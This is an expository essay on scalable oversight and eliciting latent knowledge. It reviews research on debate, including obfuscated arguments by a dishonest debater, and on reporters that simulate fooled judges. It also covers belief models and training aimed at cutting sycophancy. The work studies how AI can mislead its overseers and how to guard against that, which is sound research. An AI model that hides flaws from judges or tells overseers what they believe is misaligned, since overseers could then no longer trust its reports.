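Developers could also get fewer wrong labels by preparing their judges better than the people in the reading and trust experiments were prepared. A critic who says that no realizable process produces good judges might mean that people can't learn a model's concepts at all, that teaching them would take more resources than any developer would spend, or just that nobody has yet shown that people can learn them. The evidence is quite different for each of these claims.

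### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The claim that people can't learn a model's concepts at all looks weakest in chess. AlphaZero is a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without human games, and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from its network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

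They represent a concept as a vector *v* in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes for a position. To find one, they compare the line of play AlphaZero chooses with worse lines that its search explored and rejected. They look for the vector with the smallest sum of absolute entries such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations at that step of the better and the worse line. For plans that avoid something, they reverse the inequality.

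This produces many candidate concepts, some of them familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. To find the useful ones, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's games didn't describe them consistently better than activations from human games. Less than 1.8% of the candidates passed both filters.

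The grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
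| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses adding up to a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error across the concepts must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement.

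The grandmasters' improvement on the second set of puzzles is weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that the second set may have been easier, or that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. A control group that studied random AlphaZero games could have tested the second possibility. The researchers ran that control with the AI student, which learned much less from random positions than from examples of a concept, but not with people. They call the human study a proof of concept.

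One of the puzzles shows what the grandmaster could learn from AlphaZero. The grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the shelter of Black's king, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without that advance, White would be losing. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

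The concept itself remains hard to express. Schut and colleagues admit that the common element in its puzzles may not be obvious, and they describe it only roughly, as exploiting weaknesses for long-term ends. They think a truly new concept might need a new word. They avoided the problem by teaching from examples, which works in chess because a player can show understanding by choosing a move.

A judge of translations, however, has to tell what a model's variables mean. Engineers who had studied the SmartVault's predictor in this way might become good at forecasting its output without being able to tell whether one of its variables means "the diamond is in the room". They could even pass a test on the effects of edits to the network, which is one of the conditions a defender of the standard might set.

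Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't yet share. They taught a language model new words that control the length and variety of its responses, which shows that a model can learn a word for something people want. They didn't test the harder half of the proposal, which is whether people can learn a word for something only the model represents.

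### Judges with an assistant

A developer could have AI systems point out what matters in each case instead of teaching the judge everything. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that judging an argument is easier than answering the question.

Experiments with human judges have given fairly encouraging results, though the best known are a few years old. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they couldn't read, while two language models that could read them argued for opposing answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an earlier experiment with human debaters, Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time with debate,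 and 74% of the time when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

These judges did much better than the high school graduates in Palod and colleagues' experiment, whom arguments for and against an answer helped only a little. One likely reason is that the debaters could quote the story and the judges could rely on the quotations being real. A debater in the SmartVault could quote the predictor's computation, but the judge wouldn't be able to read it. And 88% accuracy still means a 12% error rate, far higher than Christiano and colleagues have in mind for training a reporter.

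Criticism from a single AI can help too. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. Its measurements also suggested that models have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't put into critiques. If so, a judge who relies on a model's critiques may still lack some of that knowledge.

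### Flaws that nobody can find

For long arguments, researchers have proposed *recursive* debate. One debater divides a claim into smaller ones, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that a person can check. In theory, this lets people settle questions far too complex to work through alone. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a dishonest debater to win.

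Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both sides can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so both know that the argument has a flaw. But the opponent has to pick a range that contains a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find one. The opponent will probably pick a range that contains no factor, and the judge will see a true claim upheld.

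This is an *obfuscated argument*, meaning one with a flaw that neither side can find efficiently. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments also arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. A more careful judge wouldn't help, because the judge already evaluates everything the debaters present correctly.

In *prover-estimator debate*, the opponent no longer has to say where the flaw is. The prover divides a claim into subclaims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives probabilities for them. The prover then chooses which subclaim to pursue. In each round, the prover earns a reward for correctly predicting whether the estimator's latest probability is too high or too low, given its probabilities for the subclaims. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

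If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover obscures the flaw again in the next round, the error falls to 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw it can't find either.

The guarantee relies on a measure of how delicate an argument is. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being overturned, the main claim has a probability of at most ρε of being overturned. Suppose a claim has three true subclaims and holds if any two of them stand. At least two subclaims must be overturned to overturn the claim, which has a probability of at most 1.5ε, so ρ is 1.5. If the claim needs all three, as in a mathematical proof, ρ is 3.

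For a debate with *d* levels, the main theorem compares two provers:

- An honest prover with a stable argument expects to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1).
- Against a suitable estimator, a prover that is right on a fraction *p* of questions expects to earn at most *p*/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η can be made small by giving the estimator more computation.

Training should therefore reward provers for being right, and a developer could tell from the prover's average payoff whether the training had worked. With ten levels and three subclaims at each, an opponent who guesses where the flaw is will find it about once in 3^10 (59,049) debates. If ρ is 1.5, prover-estimator debate needs on the order of 1.5^10 (about 58) debates to give a useful training signal, but if ρ is 3, it needs about as many as guessing does.

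The estimator needs only limited extra computation than the prover, but the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims per step. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to divide claims into a few subclaims at a time.

The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim in its argument, and at least one way of dividing the problem must be stable. If every usable argument is unstable, the method rejects the prover even when the prover is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error. The theorem concerns averages over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in every debate.

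The most important assumption for the dispute about fooled judges is that human judgment is correct on the small questions at the bottom. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work. The theorem also applies only to questions whose answers a person could in principle check with a long enough argument. It does not apply if no chain of questions that people understand leads from the predictor's physics to "someone has tampered with the camera".

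The theorem's history is also a reason for some humility about expert judgment. An earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's current authors found and fixed the mistake.

### When learning costs more than training

In one round of their builder-breaker game, Christiano and colleagues set aside the difficulties with debate and assume that it or a similar method produces honest AI assistants that help people do science. People learn as much as they can about the world, use that knowledge to operate the SmartVault in ways an ordinary observer couldn't follow, and label what happened. A reporter that simulated an unassisted person would get these cases wrong, so the labels would count against it.

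The breaker answers that the predictor learned differently from people, who learn from arguments, experiments and explanations. It learned through gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's parameters to improve its predictions. Christiano and colleagues see no particular reason why both processes should produce the same knowledge with the same resources. For example, they think a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train than one that only predicts the shape.

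If so, assistants good enough to teach people everything the predictor knows could cost far more to train than the predictor. The developer would have to stop before the assistants were that good, and training could produce a reporter that simulates the best-informed people the budget allows. Its answers would look right to those people in every training case, but it would miss tampering based on something they never had time to learn.

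This argument about budget depends on Christiano and colleagues' requirement that a solution add little to the cost of training the predictor. They present the difference in cost as plausible, which is enough for a method meant to work in the worst case but doesn't tell a developer how large the difference will be.

The chess study offers some indirect evidence on whether teaching can help human judges. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the AI student reached a level on some concepts that had taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. So learning a concept from a teacher can take much less training than discovering it. But the student was an earlier version of the same network, an advantage people don't have. There may also be too many concepts to teach. Schut and colleagues tested 13 on people, but in one layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's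 games span 412 more dimensions than positions from human games, a difference they treat as a rough proxy for extra concepts.

The builder next proposes skipping human science and using *imitative generalization*, which searches directly for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. A model learns to forecast what people, with AI assistance, would predict after adopting any given change, and the search compares changes using those forecasts. Ideally, people would gain the predictor's understanding of transistors and keep their own concept of a diamond. The breaker replies with the worst case of ontology mismatch, in which the picture that predicts best contains no concept of a diamond.

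Evidence from chess is mixed on whether strong models discard familiar concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) recovered many human concepts from the network, although it had never seen a human game. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but in deeper layers the figure fell to 50–65%. The drop could mean that the deeper layers had discarded the concepts, or that they held them in a form the researchers' method couldn't read. A judge would have trouble in either case, but a better method might help in the second.

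Chess is probably a favorable domain, since people and networks start from the same board and pieces. Findings like these also come from particular networks, while Christiano and colleagues ask what the worst possible network might do. *unsupervised methods for concept discovery in alphazero*, a forum post, mentions Collin Burns's argument that unsupervised concept discovery could offer an average-case approach to ELK. A developer might reasonably settle for an average-case method if the only alternative were waiting for one that works in every case.

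### Understanding a proof after an AI has found it

Even if people don't have the resources to discover what an AI knows, they may be able to understand it once the AI has written it down. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about inspecting a finished network, and there is now a real example in mathematics.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and decades of research had made it only slightly faster. Progress on finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of *n* points had similarly stalled at about *n*³ steps. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower either exponent and used these assumptions to argue that other problems were hard.

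Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic, discovered an algorithm that lowers both exponents. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches without success. After Claude's discovery, they worked to understand, simplify and strengthen the algorithm and to find further consequences.

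They can now explain the main idea briefly. Both problems reduce to computing a small selection of entries in the product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Don Coppersmith's 1982 algorithm computes the whole product. The new algorithm modifies it to skip operations that contribute only to entries outside that selection. This saves a lot of work because of features of an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed in the same month.

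So people can understand something they failed to discover. But this is only one case, involving leading specialists and an unusually favorable kind of knowledge. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but if it does, the result is true even if a specialist misunderstood the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean similarly in debates, because proofs depend on every step and may never be stable enough for their method.

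The algorithm was also already in human terms. It uses matrices, graphs and identities that specialists had known for four decades, so nobody had to work out what Claude's internal variables stood for. Understanding the proof doesn't reveal how Claude found it, because the written argument could be correct and easy to follow even if it bore little resemblance to the computation that produced it. Readers can still check a proof without knowing its source. But if a reporter's answer is that the diamond is in the room, no proof comes with it, and the people judging it have to find out what the predictor represents.

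## Mathematical results on imperfect and perfect feedback

Friedl and colleagues prove that training could produce a dishonest reporter even if the judges find out what the predictor represents and every label they give in training is correct. Other work shows that developers can sometimes learn what they need from judges who are often wrong. So success depends a great deal on what a developer is entitled to assume beyond the accuracy of the labels.

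### Honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl and colleagues describe training with a *causal influence diagram*, a network of variables in which arrows show what affects what. Most of the variables describe the world, but one is the agent's answer, with arrows into it from whatever the agent can observe, and another is the reward that developers use in training. In a diagram of the SmartVault, the diamond's location and the state of the camera cable would affect the video, the video would affect the judge's verdict, and the reward would depend on whether the reporter's answer matched that verdict. No arrow would run directly from the diamond's location to the reward, because developers can't reward an answer for matching something they can't observe.

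Conditions can change. Thieves might become more common, or a recording might replace the camera's signal. An agent is *robustly capable* if its answers earn the highest possible expected reward under every such change. The diagram also allows exact definitions of truth and honesty:

- An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the variable in question.
- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable, given what the agent observes.

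In Friedl and colleagues' example, a football referee who repeats a linesman's rare mistake is honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so ignores a correct report and disallows a valid goal. The first referee lacks information, while the second has a bad model of the world.

If an agent's observations determine the right answer, and its answers affect only its own reward, then in almost all environments there is a level of capability above which its honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. This gives developers some reason to hope that rewarding correct answers will produce honesty.

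The paper greatly simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent's model has the same variables as the real world and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them, so there is no ontology mismatch. Its negative results therefore apply even when nobody has to work out which of the predictor's variables means "diamond".

### Perfect labels are not enough

Friedl and colleagues first consider judges who make mistakes in training. A mistake is *learnable* if the judge's most likely verdict, given what the agent observes, differs from the most likely truth. For example, judges who are fooled by every recording make learnable mistakes, provided the agent can detect recordings. If judges instead err at random on 10% of yes-or-no cases, their mistakes aren't learnable, because the best guess about their verdict is still the truth. If training includes learnable mistakes, every robustly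 capable agent simulates the judge, because an honest agent would lose points wherever the labels are wrong.

The second theorem is about judges who make no mistakes in training at all. It assumes that they would make one somewhere else, and that the training method is *indifferent* between agents that do equally well in training, meaning that for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. The proof goes roughly like this:

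1. Consider two goals an agent might have. One is to give the answer most likely to be true, and the other is to match the judge's verdict.
2. The judge is always right in training, so both goals call for the same answers there.
3. Imagine an agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in every situation. It earns full marks in training.
4. Because the method is indifferent between agents with full marks, it may produce this one.
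5. In a situation where the judge would be fooled, this agent gives the judge's wrong answer.

The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the indifference assumption. The abstract states more broadly that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behavior is certain to produce an honest agent. But the theorem doesn't exclude the possibility that a method that scores only behavior could have an inductive bias toward honest reporters, perhaps because simulating a person takes more computation. It also gives no probabilities, so the chance of getting the simulator could be one in a million or close to one.

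Rewarding the reporter for honesty doesn't avoid the problem either. Economists have designed rules that make honesty the best strategy. In one kind of sealed-bid auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. However, this works because the auctioneer hands over the object every time. Friedl and colleagues point out that a reporter has to stay honest after training, when there may be nobody rewarding its answers.

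The main consequence for the dispute about fooled judges is that reliable judges would not be enough. Even a developer who removed every mistake from the training data would have no guarantee of correct translations, so critics who object only that real judges make mistakes do not go far enough.

A defender of idealized judgment could correctly reply that the theorem doesn't apply to an ideal judge, because it requires a judge who errs somewhere. If a judge would be right in every possible situation, simulating the judge and telling the truth are the same. But the paper derives the theorem from a more general lemma, which covers any two goals that agree in training and differ elsewhere. Suppose a team fully understands the predictor but labels only easy cases. The guard at the SmartVault would have given the same labels, so training on them could produce a reporter that simulates the guard,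 even though the guard labeled nothing.

Ideal judges are an advantage only if they label cases that would fool lesser judges. Each such case rules out some simulators, but a simulator of a more careful observer could still fit the data.

### Correcting for what the judge believed

Wrong labels can also be useful. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people rated videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed from the camera's angle to be holding it, and people approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as a judgment of what people believed had happened. If developers know that a rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they can conclude that the rater likes grasping and reward actual grasping.

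To make this precise, Lang and Forré assume that a person judges events by their *features*, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. They use three lists of numbers:

- λ(ξ) gives the extent to which each feature is really present in a course of events ξ.
- ε(*o*) gives the extent to which the person believes each feature is present after seeing observation *o*.
- *R* gives how much the person values each feature.

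The person's score for an observation is ε(*o*) · *R*, the sum of each believed feature multiplied by its value. The events' real worth to that person is λ(ξ) · *R*. Developers see only the scores, but if they also know ε, they may be able to work backward to *R*. Lang and Forré call the combination of ε and the features a *belief model*.

An example with invented numbers shows how. A guard cares about two features, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is gone".

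| What the guard sees | Belief that it is there | Belief that it is gone | Guard's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diamond | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| An empty vault | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let *v* be the value of having the diamond and *w* the value of its being gone. The scores give two equations:

0.9*v* + 0.1*w* = 0.9

0*v* + 1*w* = 0

So *w* is 0 and *v* is 1. Suppose an AI compares a plan that protects the diamond with one that leaves a perfect fake. The guard would score both videos at 0.9. With the recovered values, the plan that protects the diamond is worth 1 and the fake is worth 0, so the guard's mistake no longer affects the choice, even though the guard is still fooled.

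Systematic errors are usually worse than random ones, but their predictability helps here, because a developer can correct for an error only if they know when it happens.

Recovery fails if the guard only ever sees videos of a diamond, however many videos there are. The single remaining equation, 0.9*v* + 0.1*w* = 0.9, fits the values 1 and 0, but it also fits 0.9 and 0.9, which would mean the guard doesn't care where the diamond is, and 0 and 9, which would mean the guard wants it gone.

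Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the beliefs people form across all the observations *linearly cover* the combinations of features that can really occur. This means that one can build each combination by scaling those beliefs and adding or subtracting them. In the example, the real combination for a safe diamond is (1, 0), which equals (0.9, 0.1) divided by 0.9, minus one ninth of (0, 1). The guard never has to be certain that the diamond is there, or even see a case that would justify certainty.

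The condition applies to exact scores, and small scoring errors can matter if the beliefs are too similar. Suppose the guard's two beliefs were (0.9, 0.1) and (0.89, 0.11), with true scores of 0.9 and 0.89. If the guard rounded the first score down to 0.89, a developer would recover 0.89 as the value of both features and conclude that the guard was indifferent to theft.

### Where the belief model comes from

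A wrong belief model can do similar damage even if the scores are exact. Suppose one video of a diamond is clean and another has a faint glitch that gives away a recording. The guard doesn't notice the glitch, believes (0.9, 0.1) both times and gives both videos 0.9. The developer, who overestimates the guard, assumes that the glitch changed the guard's belief to (0.1, 0.9). The equations become

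0.9*v* + 0.1*w* = 0.9

0.1*v* + 0.9*w* = 0.9

and the solution is *v* = *w* = 0.9. The developer has mistaken a lapse of attention for a lack of interest in the diamond.

Staged robberies could prevent some of this. A developer can show the guard a doctored video and ask what the guard thinks happened. But the belief model also has to be right about robberies nobody has thought of staging. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down an exact model, and point out that we don't even have a list of the features people use.

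Lang and Forré therefore look for a less exact model to use in place of the true one. A substitute model *covers* the true one if it can represent every set of values and every pattern of scores that the true model allows. This holds if a linear translation leads from the substitute's features to the person's features and agrees with the person's beliefs about what they observe. If a substitute covers the true model and its own beliefs leave no ambiguity, it can recover what people value without a list of human features. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model. They are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which already translate linearly from a language model's internal activations to features people can interpret. They call this a preliminary proposal and leave the experiments to others.

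A human simulator is unexpectedly useful here because it predicts what a person would conclude, which is what a belief model must supply. A developer who tried to train an honest reporter and got a human simulator instead would have half of what this method requires.

The missing half is λ, the features that are really present. The plan with the fake gets a worth of 0 only if something establishes that the diamond is gone and expresses this in features that connect with the guard's, which is the translation problem again. A substitute model could avoid naming the features, but it would still need the linear translation to exist, and nothing guarantees one in the messy mismatch that worries Christiano and colleagues. So the method shows how to learn people's values from mistaken judges if the knowledge is already in usable form, but it doesn't extract that knowledge.

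Still, this result comes closer than the others to using an idealized judgment. The quantity λ(ξ) · *R* is the score people would give if their beliefs about the features were right. Lang and Forré call λ idealized because people may be unable to compute it even when they can see everything, just as someone can read a whole proof and be unable to tell whether it is correct. Developers can infer the idealized judgment from people who can't make it themselves, but they have to know exactly how those people go wrong.

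This also explains why flawed labels can suffice here when perfect ones did not for Friedl and colleagues. Friedl and colleagues allow the agent to have any goal that fits its training, whereas Lang and Forré allow only goals that add up the values of a fixed set of features and assume that developers know what the judges believed. These assumptions rule out most rival explanations before anyone collects labels.

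### Telling mistakes from aims

Without the assumptions, a developer cannot in general learn from the judges' behavior alone which of their verdicts were mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a *reward function R*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner p*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and errors. Together these produce a policy *p*(*R*) = π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. An observer sees only π. They make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the whole policy and can therefore predict the person perfectly.

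Imagine that the guard approves every plan whose video shows a diamond, including the doctored ones. The natural explanation is that the guard wants the diamond to be safe and trusts videos too much. Other explanations fit equally well:

- The guard wants nothing, and approving such videos is a fixed habit.
- The guard values approving such videos for its own sake, and does it without error.
- The guard wants the diamond to be stolen, but has a planner that always pursues the opposite of what the guard wants.

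Any reward function fits any policy if we choose the right planner, because for any policy there is a planner that produces it whatever the person wants.

The paper's main point is that our usual preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out these contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy it explains, because a short program can recover the policy by applying the explanation's planner to its reward function. Equally short programs can turn the policy into any of the contrived explanations in which the person wants nothing, or wants exactly what they do. Those explanations are therefore about as simple as any can be. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any explanation also gives another of nearly the same complexity, in which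 the person wants the opposite.

These claims hold for "reasonable" programming languages. Somebody could design a language in which a single character stands for the true explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that nobody has a settled account of which languages are reasonable.

They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is and when it operates. An explanation on which the person never makes a mistake needs no such details. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include that difference.

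*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the problem to choosing between two scientific theories that will always make identical predictions. No data could change which theory is more likely, but this makes no practical difference, because we could predict equally well with either. But the choice between possible aims matters a great deal, because an AI that decided the guard wanted the diamond stolen would help the thief.

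A correct label for a secret theft would distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, whereas further observation of a person would not help separate their aims from their errors.

### What follows for idealized judgment

We judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people have no real aims or that nobody can find out what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share some assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and say that observation alone can't supply them. They hope that a small number of such assumptions, together with enough data, would settle the rest.

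The theorem also doesn't make idealized judgments unknowable. The policy covers every situation, which could include having studied the predictor for a year under good conditions. An observer who knew the whole policy could look up what the person would endorse there, but couldn't learn from it that this endorsement counts and the guard's doesn't. That has to be assumed, and the idealized-judgment standard can serve as the assumption. Its defenders then have to argue for their choice of conditions, because even a complete record of what people endorse can't justify it. The same difficulty arises in Boghossian's example of someone who calls a cow a horse on a dark night, since a record of what the person calls a horse doesn't show which uses are mistakes.

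The theorem seems less of a threat for questions about diamonds than for questions about values, though, because with diamonds we don't have to rely on behavior alone. Opening the vault can show that the guard was wrong, assuming that "diamond" meant diamond, which hardly anybody would dispute. We have no comparable way to check whether somebody who spends too much on chocolate is weak-willed or just likes chocolate.

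Lang and Forré's belief model is a much stronger assumption of the same general kind. It specifies in advance which part of each score comes from error, so what people value can be inferred from the rest. This is why the two results are compatible, and why the developer who overestimated the guard went so badly wrong.

### Growing an oracle from easy cases

The remaining argument is about whether developers could start from a small set of correct labels and extend it safely. It is less formal than the others, and its proponents looked for an impossibility proof but did not find one.

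A reporter is *cautious* if it never outputs "yes" when the right answer is "no". It may output "no" when the right answer is "yes", so a developer who acts only on a "yes" can miss good plans but never approves a bad one. Suppose there is a method that takes correct labels for some cases and a predictor that has computed the relevant facts, and always produces a cautious reporter that outputs "yes" for at least one new case.

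The developers start with SmartVault plans that use a single actuator, which people can judge perfectly. The method gives them a reporter that also answers "yes" for a few plans with two actuators. Because the reporter is cautious, these "yes" answers must be right, so the developers add them to the labeled data. They then train a new predictor on different sensor readings if necessary, and apply the method again. A combined reporter that answers "yes" whenever any earlier reporter does is still cautious. As long as the developers can keep finding suitable predictors, the process can stop only when there is no correct "yes" left to add. The combined reporter would then be an oracle, which answers the question correctly in every case.

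Such a guarantee seems too good to be true, because the method would have to extend human concepts to situations no human had considered. Suppose the question is whether a dog is healthy after surgery, and a plan would turn the dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. A diamond that underwent the same change would be as good as before. To treat the two cases differently, a reporter would need information about what people care about in dogs and diamonds, which the labels don't include. On this argument, a method with such a guarantee probably can't exist.

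Critics have made several good objections to the argument, including that it changes the subject. It starts with questions that have clear answers, but its surprising conclusion comes from questions whose meaning is in doubt. If we leave those out, as Christiano and colleagues do by considering only narrow questions, an oracle for the rest is less mysterious. If we include them, it is much harder to believe that a suitable predictor is always available, so it isn't surprising that assuming one has odd consequences.

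The process also might never reach the hard cases. For example, a program that decides whether essays are about astrology could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay. It would improve forever without getting any better at understanding difficult essays.

Perfect caution is also unrealistic. If each added label had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that 5,000 of them were all right would be less than 1%. The argument's proponents suggest requiring agreement between several reporters trained on different sensors, such as cameras, microphones and LiDAR. But reporters that learn from the same human labels may well share mistakes, as human judges on a panel do.

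The most serious objection is that repetition can't create information. The labels the method generates follow from the original labels, the predictors and the method's assumptions. If those are enough to settle the hard cases, repetition is only a slow way of working out the answer. Otherwise, the method has to guess and is no longer cautious. The proponents largely accept this, but reply that nobody knows how far the easy cases settle the hard ones.

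One way to investigate the method is to look for two possible worlds in which it receives the same information but the right answer to some new question differs. A reporter that is guaranteed to be cautious must answer "no" to that question in both. The proponents object that, by this reasoning, a computer couldn't learn to tell cats from dogs either, since the labeled photographs always fit some other distinction too. But an ordinary image classifier comes with no guarantee. It relies on an inductive bias that usually favors the distinction people had in mind, and it sometimes gets a photograph wrong.

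A developer may not need the word "always." A cautious reporter that recognized many safe plans and then stopped would never become an oracle, but it could still protect the diamond, since the AI could choose among the plans the reporter had approved. To trust those approvals, the developer would need more than correct labels for the easy cases. They would need a justified assumption about what training favors, or evidence about what is happening inside the model.

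## Using the standard without an ideal judge

Ideal judges aren't available, but a developer may be able to describe one to a model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests a way to do this. Each training example has a label describing its judge, so the model can learn to behave differently for different judges. After training, the developer gives the model a label describing a better judge than any in the data and hopes it behaves accordingly.

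For the SmartVault, some training answers might come from people who watched the video and others from people who opened the vault. The developer would then ask the trained reporter to answer as if it were a judge who knows everything the predictor knows.

### Describing a better judge

In the paper's arithmetic experiment, a small language model sees a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and has to decide whether the answer is correct. The label states how suggestible the judge is. A number *s* measures this and sets the reward for agreeing with a wrong answer:

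| User's answer | Model's verdict | Reward if *s* = 0.5 | Reward if *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Right | "Correct" | 1 | 1.5 |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 | 0 |

The researchers trained the model with values of *s* from 0.5 to 1.5, then tested it with a label for a judge who gives no credit for false agreement. The rate of false agreement was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% after training with shuffled labels. The result varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 15.8 percentage points). Six of the nine runs learned to follow the label, while the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the model was before training.

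The rewards make this test easier than it sounds. Whenever *s* is below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earns more than accepting it, so the training data included many judges who rewarded the right behavior, and the labels let the model identify them. Without labels, and with values of *s* spread evenly, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer would have earned the same on average. The test label described a judge who was stricter than the training judges but no more knowledgeable.

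The second experiment comes closer to what the idealized-judgment standard needs, because no training example showed the target behavior. The researchers trained a model on political articles with four slants, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labeled each with its slant. They then asked the model for unbiased articles. It was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The same model had scored 82.0% before it saw the biased articles, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop. The grader was an AI model from the same family as the one that wrote the training articles, so the researchers treat the result more as evidence that labels help than as a measure of how much.

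Both tasks are much easier than translating from an unfamiliar ontology. Anyone can check a one-digit sum, so the researchers could say exactly how each judge went wrong. They also chose the political slants themselves, and the model had learned what "unbiased" means from human writing. But a developer can't describe how judges go wrong about kinds of tampering that nobody has imagined. No training answer would come from somebody who understood the predictor, so the label for such a judge could lead the reporter either to translate directly or to simulate what people imagine a very well-informed judge would say, and somebody would still have to find out which it was doing.

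### Scoring explanations by prediction

A developer could also measure what an explanation helps people predict, rather than whether they accept it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that reading a faithful explanation should make anyone better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions.

In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second AI model, the predictor (unrelated to the SmartVault's), then guesses what the first would answer about a similar patient who differs in at most two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If *A* is the share of correct guesses, the score is

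(*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without).

For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, they would cut the error rate from 20% to 14%, for a score of 6/20, or 30%.

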